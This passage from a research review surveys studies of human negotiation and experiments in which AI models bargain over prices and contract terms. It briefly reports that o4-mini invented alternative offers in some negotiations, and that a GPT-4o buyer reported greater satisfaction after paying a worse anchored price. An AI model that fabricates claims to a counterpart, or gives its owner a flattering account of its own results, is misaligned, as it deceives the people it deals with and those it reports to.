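Ambitious negotiators tend to make ambitious first offers, which act as anchors. An influential 2001 study by Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler examined the advantage of making the first offer, using the sale of a pharmaceutical plant. In 2005 Dan Orr and Chris Guthrie combined 19 results on anchoring in negotiation and found a medium to large effect on sale prices. Their analysis did not cover failed negotiations or how the other side felt about the deal.

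Petrowsky and colleagues covered all three outcomes in a synthesis of 374 results from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. They measured effects in standard deviations, the typical distance of a single result from the average. Negotiators who opened ambitiously ended up 1.14 standard deviations better off than those who opened moderately, and those who made the first offer did 0.42 better than those who went second. Both figures measure the value one side claimed, not the joint surplus.

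Publication bias may explain some of this advantage. Journals are less likely to print experiments that find no effect, and Petrowsky and colleagues used seven methods to check for this. The corrected estimates for going first range from −0.13 to 0.32, so the advantage could be zero. For ambitious openings, the lowest corrected estimate is still 0.32. The effects also shrink as negotiations become more complex. Across all their measures of value claimed, the average effect was 1.17 when price was the only issue and 0.71 when there were three or more issues.

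Ambitious first offers also led to more impasses, an effect of 0.42 standard deviations, and left the other side less satisfied by about the same amount. None of the seven methods found publication bias in the result on impasses. But that result rests on only 13 comparisons from seven studies, because most experiments on first offers ignore failed negotiations. All 13 comparisons involved negotiations over a single price.

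As a rough calculation, suppose a seller faces Barry and Friedman's range of $25, would normally get half of it, and fails to agree in 10% of cases after a moderate opening. Under a standard conversion of the effect on impasses, about 19% of negotiations fail after an ambitious opening. The seller's average gain from a completed deal rises by 1.14 or 0.32 standard deviations, which is about $6.41 or $1.80 using the standard deviation of $5.62 in Barry and Friedman's data.

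| Seller's opening | Chance of a deal | Seller's gain if they agree | Seller expects | Buyer expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 90% | $12.50 | $11.25 | $11.25 | $22.50 |
| Ambitious, uncorrected effect (1.14) | 81% | $18.91 | $15.27 | $4.92 | $20.19 |
| Ambitious, lowest corrected effect (0.32) | 81% | $14.30 | $11.55 | $8.64 | $20.19 |

The seller earns more on average with the ambitious opening in both cases, but only 30 cents more under the lower estimate. The expected total falls by 10% either way. A seller who looked only at completed deals would see the higher price and miss the lost sales. The seller's advantage also depends on how often negotiations fail after a moderate opening. If 30% do, about 48% fail after an ambitious one, and under the lower estimate the seller then does worse than with a moderate opening.

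To find out why ambitious openings have these effects, Petrowsky and colleagues ran two further experiments with more than 1,000 online participants each. In one, participants buying the pharmaceutical plant could pay at most $25 million, and the seller opened at $21 million, $26 million, $31 million or $36 million. Higher openings drew higher counteroffers but also made the buyers expect an impasse. The expected impasses and the damage to the relationship were linked mainly to anger and to seeing the seller as unpleasant. The other experiment, in which the sale of a café involved several issues, showed the same pattern but a weaker effect on counteroffers.

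These participants faced a scripted seller that refused every counteroffer below its opening price, so their answers are better evidence of how buyers react to an opening price than of how a real negotiation would end. Three of the four opening prices were also above the buyer's limit, so buyers could not accept them and had to judge whether the seller was bluffing.

### Hard and soft strategies

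Toughness throughout a negotiation has a similar effect on the price. *Being tough or being nice?* (Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues, 2014) combined 34 studies of negotiations over a fixed amount. Hard strategies produced better economic results, while the parties felt better about each other when soft strategies were used. Because the amount was fixed, these studies can't show how toughness affects joint gains.

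The tone of a negotiator's messages also affects the price. *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive* compared "warm and friendly" negotiators with "tough and firm" ones who made the same first offers. A language-processing program trained to tell the two styles apart showed that they differed mainly in length and politeness. According to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022), the researchers wrote to people selling iPhones on Craigslist, and the firm messages got larger discounts. In a laboratory negotiation over an antique sugar bowl, friendly buyers paid 15% more on average.

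The Craigslist result is useful because the sellers had real phones to sell and did not know they were in an experiment. Most of the other evidence comes from people playing roles. In Petrowsky and colleagues' collection, 366 of the 374 results come from imagined scenarios, laboratories or classrooms, and 357 come from one-time encounters. A tough style may later hurt a firm that trades with the same suppliers every month, when an annoyed supplier looks for another customer. One-time experiments leave out that harm, so they make hard tactics look better than they are in a lasting relationship.

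### Why AI agents may differ

The narrow range of ability in Barry and Friedman's sample is a reason for caution. The students had all qualified for the same kind of graduate program, and most scored within about 60 points of 600. AI models can differ far more in ability. A relation too weak to see among similar students could become visible between a small model and a flagship, in the division of the price as well as in the joint gain.

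Training also shapes a model's abilities and manner together, whereas these vary more independently in people. Among Barry and Friedman's students, ability and agreeableness were only weakly correlated (about −0.2), so the researchers could examine them separately. A new model that reasons better and is more polite than its predecessor might find more joint gains and still get worse prices. If another developer trained its next model to be firmer, comparing it with the previous one would show a change in share that has little to do with capability.

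Human impasses may also have causes that AI agents lack. In the experiments on first offers, anger was among the strongest links between high openings and expected failure. An agent that took no offense at an asking price of $36 million would keep negotiating where a person might leave, and more deals would go through. But the fear of offending people also discourages high openings, so agents whose counterparts don't take offense may make more extreme demands. In the game of hard and soft bargaining, reducing the losses from a clash led both sides to bargain hard more often, and their average payoff fell. However, language models learn from human text and may have picked up some human reactions, including the pull of anchors, so experiments have to test the models for these reactions directly.

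People and AI agents also differ in patience. Students have a class to finish and professionals have other work, so people often concede to get a negotiation over with. An agent can easily exchange hundreds of messages unless its owner sets a deadline or a budget. Under Rubinstein's model, an agent may gain an advantage over a person by being able to wait. Two equally patient agents gain only more time to search for trades, which should favor joint gains if they use it that way.

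Finally, the effect of intelligence on human negotiators may be a poor guide to the effect of capability on AI agents. The students in the price negotiation had one conversation with a stranger and little evidence of what the other side would accept. An agent could have the records of thousands of earlier negotiations, and a more capable model could use them to estimate the other side's limit more accurately. It would then get a larger share of the surplus in the kind of bargaining where test scores made no visible difference for people.

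## AI agents haggling over a price

When two agents bargain over price alone, researchers can measure how often the agents agree, how they split the surplus and whether they respect their own reservation prices, but not whether they find trades across issues. These experiments are precise because the researchers set both reservation prices and so know exactly what each side gained. Researchers can also replace one model with another while keeping everything else the same.

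### A tournament of five models

Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament among five models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and DeepSeek-V3. o3 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, which makes 25 pairings. Each pairing negotiated over the same 600 goods from Craigslist and Amazon listings, making 15,000 negotiations. For 400 of the goods, the buyer's reservation price was above the seller's. For the other 200 it was below, so the right result was no sale.

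The seller names a price, and the two sides then take turns for at most ten rounds. The agents act through tool calls, which are commands that a program carries out. They can make a binding offer, accept or reject the other side's offer, send a message, look up past prices or end the talks. Because offers and messages are separate commands, nobody has to judge whether "I might manage $900" was a proposal. All the agents had the same instructions, which advised them to open aggressively and make smaller and smaller concessions. The results therefore show how well models carry out a known strategy, and are weaker evidence of whether they would think of it themselves.

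| Model | Share as buyer | Deals closed as buyer | Share as seller | Deals closed as seller | Seller's opening price, as a multiple of its limit | Concession per round as buyer | Concession per round as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% | 3.04 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% | 2.06 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% | 2.07 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
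| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 94.4% | 49.6% | 92.1% | 1.97 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% | 2.14 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

The table covers the 400 cases in which a deal was possible and averages each model's results over its five opponents. An agent's concession rate is the fraction of the remaining distance to its own limit that it gives up in each round. Sellers, who name the first price, took more than half of the surplus in 20 of the 25 pairings.

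The models differed much more in the share of the surplus they won than in how often they closed deals. As a seller, o3 collected 73.6% of the available surplus (it closed deals in 95.6% of cases and won 77.0% of the surplus in those deals), and DeepSeek-V3 collected 45.7%. DeepSeek-V3 would have collected 47.4% if it had closed deals as often as o3, and 70.9% if it had won o3's share in the deals it did close. Among buyers, Gemini 2.5 Flash collected 21.0%. It would have collected 23.8% with o3's deal rate and 40.8% with o3's share.

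These figures average the share in each deal regardless of the item's value, so they do not translate directly into money. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 17% of the surplus when its price limit was in the lowest fifth and 30% when it was in the highest. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that expensive items leave a wider zone of possible agreement, so mistakes matter less. The shares of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro varied by only about 6 percentage points across the same range.

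Bargaining skill can do harm when no price is acceptable to both sides. In these cases, models rarely broke their own limits as buyers, but as sellers GPT-4.1 did so 2.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.9%. Most of these failures came against o3. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its limit in 11.5% of the cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%, while o3 never did so as a seller. If a buyer with a limit of $850 persuades a seller with a limit of $1,100 to sell at $800, the buyer gains $50 and the seller loses $300, a combined loss of $250. This kind of loss would not appear in an experiment that included only cases where a deal was possible.

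### What happens when one side upgrades, and when both do

Pairings of models from the same developer allow a direct test of what a better model changes. The last two columns of the following table show how much of the possible surplus the buyer and the seller collected, counting failed negotiations as zero. Each figure is the pairing's deal rate multiplied by that side's share.

| Buyer | Seller | Deals closed | Buyer collects | Seller collects |
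|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.0% | 26.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | 48.5% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.0% | 13.9% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 35.3% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | 95.0% | 37.0% | 58.0% |
| o3 | GPT-4.1 | 98.3% | 54.6% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | o3 | 96.8% | 19.0% | 77.8% |
| o3 | o3 | 99.3% | 32.1% | 67.2% |

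If only one side upgrades its model, it gains between 7 and 24 points, depending on its role and opponent, mostly at the other side's expense. For example, when a seller moves from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Pro against a Flash buyer, the seller gains 6.6 points and the buyer loses 12.6. The buyer loses more than the seller gains because more of the talks fail.

When both sides upgrade, they close more deals. The rate rises from 89.0% to 96.5% with Google's models and from 95.0% to 99.3% with OpenAI's. With 400 negotiations in each pairing, neither increase is likely to be due to chance. The two sides' combined gain is 7.5 points with Google's models and 4.3 points with OpenAI's. With Google's models, the buyer receives all of the gain and the seller ends up slightly worse off than before the upgrades. With OpenAI's models, the seller gains 9 points and the buyer loses 5. A buyer facing an o3 seller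 would still be unwise to keep GPT-4.1, because it would get 19.0% instead of 32.1%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro are two tiers of the same generation. Comparing GPT-4.1 with o3 is a less direct test of general capability, because only o3 is a reasoning model.

### Why extreme openings did not cost deals

o3 had both the highest shares and the highest deal rates, even though an agent that asks for more should lose more deals. Its sellers opened at about three times their limit, compared with about twice for the other models' sellers, and then conceded faster than any other model's. At o3's average rates, a seller with a limit of $100 would ask $304, then $192, $141 and $119. A Gemini 2.5 Pro seller with the same limit would ask $206, then $160, $134 and $120. After three concessions the two sellers ask almost the same price, but o3's has also tested whether the buyer would pay $192.

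Bergemann and colleagues describe this as price discrimination, charging each customer according to what that customer will pay. A seller that opens at $206 cannot sell for $250, even to a buyer who would have agreed to it. If the seller instead starts much higher and comes down step by step, the final price depends on how hard the buyer resists. o3 took 67.7% of the surplus when selling to a copy of itself, 77.5% when selling to DeepSeek-V3 and 88.4% when selling to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

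Refusing to concede seems to lose deals. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded most slowly as a seller and had the lowest deal rate in that role, with a share almost as high as o3's. Conceding quickly did not help either. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest, ended talks soonest and closed the fewest deals. At its average rate, a buyer gives up 89% of the distance to its limit in two concessions. If the seller is still asking for more, the buyer has almost nothing left to offer, which may be why Flash walked away more often.

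Patience helps human negotiators too. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2020 paper in which Matthew Backus and co-authors analyzed more than 25 million eBay negotiations and found that more patient buyers paid lower prices.

The tournament shows that an agent can win a larger share without closing fewer deals than other agents, but it does not show that a given agent can demand more at no risk. o3 differs from the other models in many ways besides its opening price. To measure how a high opening affects the deal rate, a researcher would have to run o3 with moderate and with extreme openings against the same buyers, but Bergemann and colleagues compared only the openings that the models chose. o3's lead in deal rate as a seller could also easily be chance, since it closed 95.6% of its deals and GPT-4.1 closed 95.2%.

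The trade-off does appear with DeepSeek-V3 buyers, though not in the averages. These buyers reached a deal with GPT-4.1 sellers in 98.8% of negotiations, with o3 sellers in 91.5% and with Gemini 2.5 Pro sellers in 87.5%. Yet o3 sellers collected about 71% of the possible surplus from them, while GPT-4.1 sellers collected 59%, so pushing harder benefited the seller even though the two sides together lost 7 points. Human negotiators who opened ambitiously in Petrowsky and colleagues' collection had the same result on average.

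### Anchors and reasoning models

High opening prices work on language models partly because they act as anchors. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, tested this by instructing seller agents to start above their target price in negotiations over 161 Craigslist items. Each agent knew only its own target price, and the researchers gave the agents random personalities so that no single personality would drive the results. They ran each of three conditions 322 times: no anchoring instruction, an anchoring seller, and an anchoring seller with a buyer who knew about the tactic.

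The results are easier to read as positions between the two targets, where 0% means the buyer got its target price and 100% means the seller did. GPT-4o was the seller for the first two buyers, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 was the seller for the other two.

| Buyer | No instruction | Seller anchors | Seller anchors, buyer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 95% |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 55% | 83% | 69% |
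| Qwen2.5 | 70% | 97% | 84% |
| QwQ (reasoning model based on Qwen2.5) | 50% | 67% | 49% |

The anchor raised the price in all four cases. Against GPT-4o, it eliminated nearly everything the buyer had negotiated. Both reasoning models paid less than their non-reasoning counterparts in every condition, so reasoning gave the buyer a larger share even without an anchor.

Whether reasoning also protects a buyer from the anchor depends on the model and on whether it has been warned about the tactic. Without a warning, o1 was no more resistant than GPT-4o, losing 28 points to the anchor while GPT-4o lost 26. With a warning, o1 lost only 14 points and GPT-4o lost 22. In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller opened at $2,850. GPT-4o, though warned, agreed to $2,400, while o1 kept returning to its own target and got the apartment for $1,950. QwQ resisted better than Qwen2.5 even without a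 warning, and with one the anchor had no effect on it. Because QwQ was developed from Qwen2.5, that pair is better evidence that the extra reasoning helps, rather than some other difference between models.

The personalities made no measurable difference. The buyers also often misjudged their own deals. In 32 of the 50 pairs of dialogues that Takenami and colleagues examined, a GPT-4o buyer reported more satisfaction after paying the anchored price than after paying the lower one. It had talked the seller down from a high opening price and apparently counted that as success. An owner who asked the agent how the negotiation went could therefore get a misleading answer.

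Everything the reasoning buyers saved came from the seller. The measure is also calculated from the agreed price, so it does not show whether anchoring made more talks fail.

### A programmed counterpart

In a negotiation between two language models, a good result may come from one agent's skill or from the other's mistakes. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a benchmark that removes this ambiguity by making every agent bargain with the same program. In each episode the program has a hidden reservation price, level of urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive), and fixed rules turn these traits into behavior. The program is more likely to accept when the offer is good for it, when its urgency is high or when the deadline is close. When it makes a counteroffer, it moves part of the way towards its reservation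 price, by an amount that depends on its traits and on the agent's concessions. A language model puts these moves into words but cannot change them.

Zhang and colleagues know the rules and the hidden traits, so they can calculate the best result an agent could expect. They can also give the agent more information and replay the same episode to find out what was holding it back. The "oracle" strategy is the best against this program but might not be the best against a person.

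Thirteen models and three simple programs played the same 1,800 episodes. Each program gave up a fixed fraction of the distance to its limit in every offer. No deal was possible in a third of the episodes. The table shows some results for the episodes where a deal was possible.

| Agent | Deals closed | Share when it closed | Surplus collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
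| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 67.2% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.8% | 64.1% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.5% | 53.1% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |
| Program that concedes 30% each time | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |

All the models except GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, closed more than 95% of the possible deals. GPT-4o-mini closed so few that a program with a single rule did twice as well. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro closed the most deals but got one of the lowest shares, so ranking the models by deal rate would have put one of the weaker bargainers first.

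General capability explains the gap between the weakest and the stronger models in the table better than it explains the differences among the stronger ones. The newer models got a much larger share than GPT-4o-mini and reached deals much more often. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also got a clearly larger share than GPT-5.4. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than its predecessor, and Google's flagship Gemini 3.1 Pro got the same share as Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller Google model that anyone can download. Each model kept a recognizable bargaining style with different kinds of counterpart. Among competent models, style seems to affect a model's share at least as much as its rank in the developer's lineup.

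The design of TERMS-Bench makes hard bargaining safer than it would be with a person. The program can walk away only after several rounds, and only if the agent's latest offer is beyond the program's limit. An extreme opening offer therefore carries almost no risk, and most failed negotiations were ones where an agent ran out of rounds or gave up. The benchmark measures how well agents claim a larger share when hard bargaining carries little risk.

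### What holds the stronger models back

Even the best models collected only about 77% of what the oracle strategy would have earned. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues gave agents the exact odds for each of the counterpart's hidden traits, based on the counterpart's moves so far. This closed 1% of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7 and made GPT-4o-mini slightly worse. They then told agents the actual traits. This closed the entire gap for Claude Opus 4.7 but only 2% for GPT-4o-mini, which could not use the information to get a much better price.

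If stronger models are limited mainly by what they do not know, an agent that learns the worst price the other side would accept, from past dealings or leaked data, could claim much more than these experiments suggest. Almost all of that gain would come from the other side, because the price negotiations already end in a deal 99% of the time.

The agents also handled the counterpart's language badly. In some episodes the counterpart's messages contained honest signs of its stance, and in others, with comparable economic rules, the wording revealed little. All 13 models collected less when the signs were present, by 1 to 6 points, though for four of them the difference was too small to be certain. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to agents conceding too much in response to friendly messages and being unsettled by pressure. Claude Opus 4.6, which collected the most overall, was one of the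 two models that lost the most when the signs were present.

The ranking stayed much the same when the researchers replaced the invented prices with data on 831 Amazon products, with a correlation of 0.90 across the eleven models they tested in both versions. The stronger models tended to gain and the weaker ones to lose. Each agent could see a public reference price for the product, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the stronger models using that price while the weaker ones did poorly in a much wider range of possible prices.

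Another version added business costs and profits. Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592, compared with $48,776 for the best simple program. The two walked away equally often, and the difference came from better prices. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 66% of its negotiations and lost money on about a third of the deals it closed.

### Strong and weak positions

A skilled negotiator should get more when it has a better alternative or more time, as Rubinstein's model predicts for the more patient side. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models respond to such advantages and compared them with people. In their scenario, the seller of a house asks $240,000 but will accept as little as $225,000, and the buyer will pay up to $235,000. Four small OpenAI models each negotiated with itself 100 times, and the human results came from an earlier experiment with the same scenario.

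The median price between people was $230,000, the midpoint between the seller's and buyer's limits. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire surplus. The reasoning model o4-mini settled at $226,300 and GPT-4.1-nano at $228,500. Sellers often revealed their limits early, despite instructions not to.

The researchers then gave one side either a strong position (a good alternative and little time pressure) or a weak one (a poor alternative and a lot of time pressure). The table shows the median price, in thousands of dollars, when the agents also had information about the house and the local market.

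| Position | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |

A seller in a strong bargaining position should get a higher price than one in a weak position, but no model's strong seller did. With o4-mini, the weak seller got $8,700 more than the strong one. Strong buyers should pay less than weak ones, but only GPT-4.1-mini's did. GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini reached the same price in all four situations. Both sides of each negotiation ran on the same model, but that does not weaken this test, because the strong position gave only one side an advantage.

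Some agents invented advantages. o4-mini made up an alternative offer in 7% of negotiations, compared with 3% for people. In other runs, its instructions gave it real advantages to mention, but it did not gain from them.

### Where the experiments disagree

Shah and colleagues' data are too narrow to support their conclusion that negotiating ability does not improve with better models. All four models they tested come from the "mini" and "nano" tiers, with no flagship for comparison. Each model also negotiated only with copies of itself, which cannot test skill at winning a larger share. Bergemann and colleagues, who paired unequal models, found that the choice of model changed a buyer's share by as much as 50 points. Shah and colleagues do show that small models fail to use an advantage, but nobody has shown with their scenario whether the newest flagships do better.

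Whether buyers or sellers do better also varies between experiments. Sellers usually won in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, while buyers got the whole surplus from two of Shah and colleagues' four models. GPT-4o buyers in Takenami and colleagues' simulations agreed to prices much closer to the seller's target than to their own, even without an anchor. The set-ups differ in who names the first price, what the agents know and what advice they receive, and each of these can move the price by more than a model upgrade does. A 60% share is therefore informative only when compared with another share from the same experiment.

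The size of the advantage from a better model is uncertain too. A buyer that upgraded alone from GPT-4.1 to o3, or from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Pro, raised its share by 13 to 21 points. Liang and Xu found that replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.2 gained the buyer fewer than 3 points. Their models were newer, and their agents also had to agree on a quantity and had less reason to focus on the price. Small models may also have caught up enough to protect their share. No experiment has settled the matter by running the older and newer pairs of models through the same negotiation.

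The experiments mostly agree that more capable models reach agreement more often, until there is little room left to improve. GPT-4o-mini closed 52% of its possible deals with the programmed counterpart, while the 2026 models closed nearly all of theirs. In the tournament, the stronger self-play pairs reached agreement rates of 96.5% and 99.3%. Most later improvement in a price-only test can then appear only as a larger share, even though the model may have learned other skills.

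The ceiling also depends on deals keeping their full value through all ten rounds, as they do in these experiments. In the tournament, talks with o3 as the seller closed more often than those with DeepSeek-V3 (95.6% against 92.1%) but took longer, averaging 6.9 rounds against 6.0. If each round made a deal worth 5% less, a rough calculation from these averages suggests that talks with either seller would realize about 67% of the original surplus. By negotiating longer, o3 would then win a larger share without increasing the total.

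## AI agents negotiating contracts with several terms

Contracts with several terms let researchers score integrative and distributive skill in the same negotiation, because some terms affect the joint surplus and others only divide it. A simple case is Deal or No Deal, a game in which two agents divide a few objects that they value differently. In one round from *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), there are three books, a hat and two balls. Agent A values each book and each ball at 2 and the hat at 0. Agent B values the hat at 6, each ball at 2 and the books at 0. If A takes the books and B takes the hat, they get 12 points between them. If they do the reverse, they get none. The balls add 4 points whoever gets them. Researchers can therefore check the books and the hat to see whether the agents found the trade, and the balls to see who claimed more.

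In the hiring negotiations in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), the manager and the candidate want opposite things on some issues and the same thing on others. They care about the remaining issues to different degrees, which makes logrolling possible.

### An order and a payment

In Liang and Xu's experiments, a buyer and a seller agree on an order quantity, which sets the joint surplus, and a payment, which divides it. The seller makes the product for $30 a unit and the buyer resells it for $60. The buyer knows whether average demand will be high (80 units) or low (40 units), while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. Actual demand varies around the average, so the buyer may end up with unsold stock. An extra unit costs half its resale price, so it is worth making only if the chance of selling it is above one half.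 The best order therefore equals average demand.

With low demand, an order of 40 units brings the buyer an expected revenue of $2,160.63. The units cost $1,200 to make, which leaves a joint surplus of about $961, and a payment of about $1,680 would split it evenly. With high demand, the best order creates a surplus more than twice as large. A buyer with high demand has a reason to hide it, because a seller who thinks the surplus is small may accept a smaller payment. But to hide it convincingly, the buyer has to order fewer units, which lowers the joint surplus.

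The two sides take turns proposing a quantity and a payment for at most ten rounds, and can add a message to each offer. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. As a benchmark, Liang and Xu used a 2015 model by Qi Feng, Guoming Lai and Lauren Lu to calculate what perfectly rational negotiators would do. It extends Rubinstein's model of alternating offers by adding private information about demand. The rational negotiators settle after 1.25 rounds on average. A buyer who goes first reveals its demand through the quantity it proposes. If the seller goes first, a buyer with high demand accepts the opening offer, and one with low demand makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts.

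In the main experiment, each of the nine models played both sides of 240 negotiations. The rest of the 9,840 negotiations paired different models or changed the set-up.

### Stronger models create more joint surplus

Agents from the lowest tier captured 91.0% of the best possible surplus, middle-tier agents 96.4% and flagship agents 98.9%. The table shows the individual models in self-play.

| Model and tier | Share of possible surplus captured | Deals that lost money for one side | Buyer's share |
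|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (lowest) | 84.6% | 36.2% | 39.8% |
| GPT-5-mini (middle) | 94.0% | 0% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.2 (flagship) | 98.2% | 0% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (lowest) | 98.7% | 2.9% | 44.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (middle) | 99.1% | 0% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (flagship) | 99.8% | 0% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (lowest) | 89.8% | 20.0% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-32B (middle) | about 96% | 1.7% | 66.8% |
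| Qwen3-Max (flagship) | 98.7% | 0% | 91.4% |

The captured surplus rose with each higher model tier in all three families, but by 14 points for OpenAI's models and only 1 point for Google's. Between the lowest and middle tiers, agents gained 5.4 points: 3.1 from fewer failed negotiations, 1.6 from fewer loss-making deals and 0.7 from better order quantities. They gained another 2.5 points between the middle tier and the flagships, nearly all from better order quantities.

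The lowest tier is weak mostly because of GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models in the experiment that do not reason before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which does reason, captured more surplus than the flagship GPT-5.2. The two weak models are also the oldest, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of other improvements. Letting GPT-5.2 reason for longer shortened the talks but did not significantly change the joint surplus or its division.

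Liang and Xu instructed the agents to refuse any contract that would lose them money. Lowest-tier agents still signed such contracts in 19.2% of their deals, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and 0.0% for the flagships. In one case, a buyer with low demand offered $2,400 for 40 units, reasoning that this left "a small profit margin", and lost $239. In another, a seller asked $900 for 45 units that cost $1,350 to make. Four in five of these errors were buyers paying more than their expected revenue, which is harder to calculate than the seller's costs.

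Liang and Xu treat this reliability as part of creating value. But 40 units was the best possible quantity, so that contract produced the full joint surplus of $961, even though the seller gained $1,200 and the buyer took a loss. Avoiding such deals is better understood as a third ability, protecting one's own limit. The experiment supports the claim that this ability improves with capability more strongly than any other.

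### The price of longer talks

Stronger models also negotiated for longer. The lowest tier took 2.75 rounds on average, the middle tier 2.93 and the flagships 3.25. The overall average was 2.98 rounds, more than twice the rational benchmark of 1.25. When Liang and Xu reduced a deal's value for every extra round, the agents lost between 25% and 39% of the best possible surplus. The loss was smallest when both sides were patient and largest when the buyer was very impatient. Delay accounted for 21 to 34 percentage points of the loss, and failed negotiations and poor terms accounted for the rest.

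With this penalty, the stronger models' advantage disappeared. The lowest tier kept 65.4% of the possible surplus, the middle tier 68.0% and the flagships 65.3%. Qwen3-Max, the slowest model, fell to 50.8%. But agents can exchange offers within seconds, so the penalty would be realistic only if each round had to wait for something slower, such as a person's approval.

Opening offers explain part of the delay. Sellers who went first proposed 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the two possible demands. An order of 60 wastes 17% of the joint surplus if demand is high and 38% if it is low, so the buyer has good reason to correct it. Buyers who went first proposed 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, which largely revealed their private information.

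Some buyers nevertheless seem to have hidden high demand. Final orders from high-demand buyers averaged 74.3 units instead of 80, and 39% of them were more than 5% too small, while only 1.4% were more than 5% too large. Arithmetic mistakes would probably not be so one-sided. Among these buyers, flagship models ordered an average of 77.7 units and models from the lowest tier 70.5, so the stronger models gave up less joint surplus in this way.

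### Who gets the surplus

Liang and Xu summarize their results as capability creating value and patience dividing it. Of the variation in joint surplus that their four experimental factors explained, the model's tier accounted for 66% and the patience assigned to the two agents for 7%. For the buyer's share, tier accounted for 8% of the explained variation and patience for 90%. However, the four factors together explained only 7% of all the variation in joint surplus and 15% of the variation in shares. The weak link between tier and share is also little evidence about distributive skill, because each model negotiated against itself.

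The pairings of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 are a better test. The table shows the average profits over the 240 negotiations in each pairing. The largest possible total was about $1,561.

| Buyer | Seller | Buyer's profit | Seller's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | $655 | $777 | $1,432 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | $824 | $680 | $1,504 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | $562 | $931 | $1,493 |
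| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | $607 | $926 | $1,534 |

A buyer that upgrades alone gains $169, of which $72 is new value and $97 comes out of the seller's profit. A seller that upgrades alone gains $154, of which $61 is new value and $93 comes out of the buyer's profit. In both cases, about 60% of the gain is a transfer from the other side. If the buyer upgrades after the seller has, the buyer gains $45 and the seller loses only $5. If both start with GPT-5-mini and both upgrade, the total rises by $102, but the buyer ends up $48 worse off. The more capable agents here were better both at creating value and at claiming a larger share of it.

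The advantage is harder to predict between models from different developers. Liang and Xu ran 1,440 negotiations between the three flagships, and all of them ended in agreement. The next table shows the buyer's share in each combination, along with the self-play results.

| Buyer | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini 3 Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
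| Qwen3-Max | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

As a buyer, Qwen3-Max won the largest share against every seller, but as a seller it gave away the most to every buyer. All three models capture over 98% of the surplus in self-play, so models that are similarly good at creating value can get very different shares of it. Records of the models' reasoning suggest why. As a seller, Qwen3-Max mostly added a small margin to its costs and responded passively to the buyer. Gemini 3 Pro opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus. These offers often combined a nearly efficient quantity with an extreme price, only 4% to 6% above the seller's cost.

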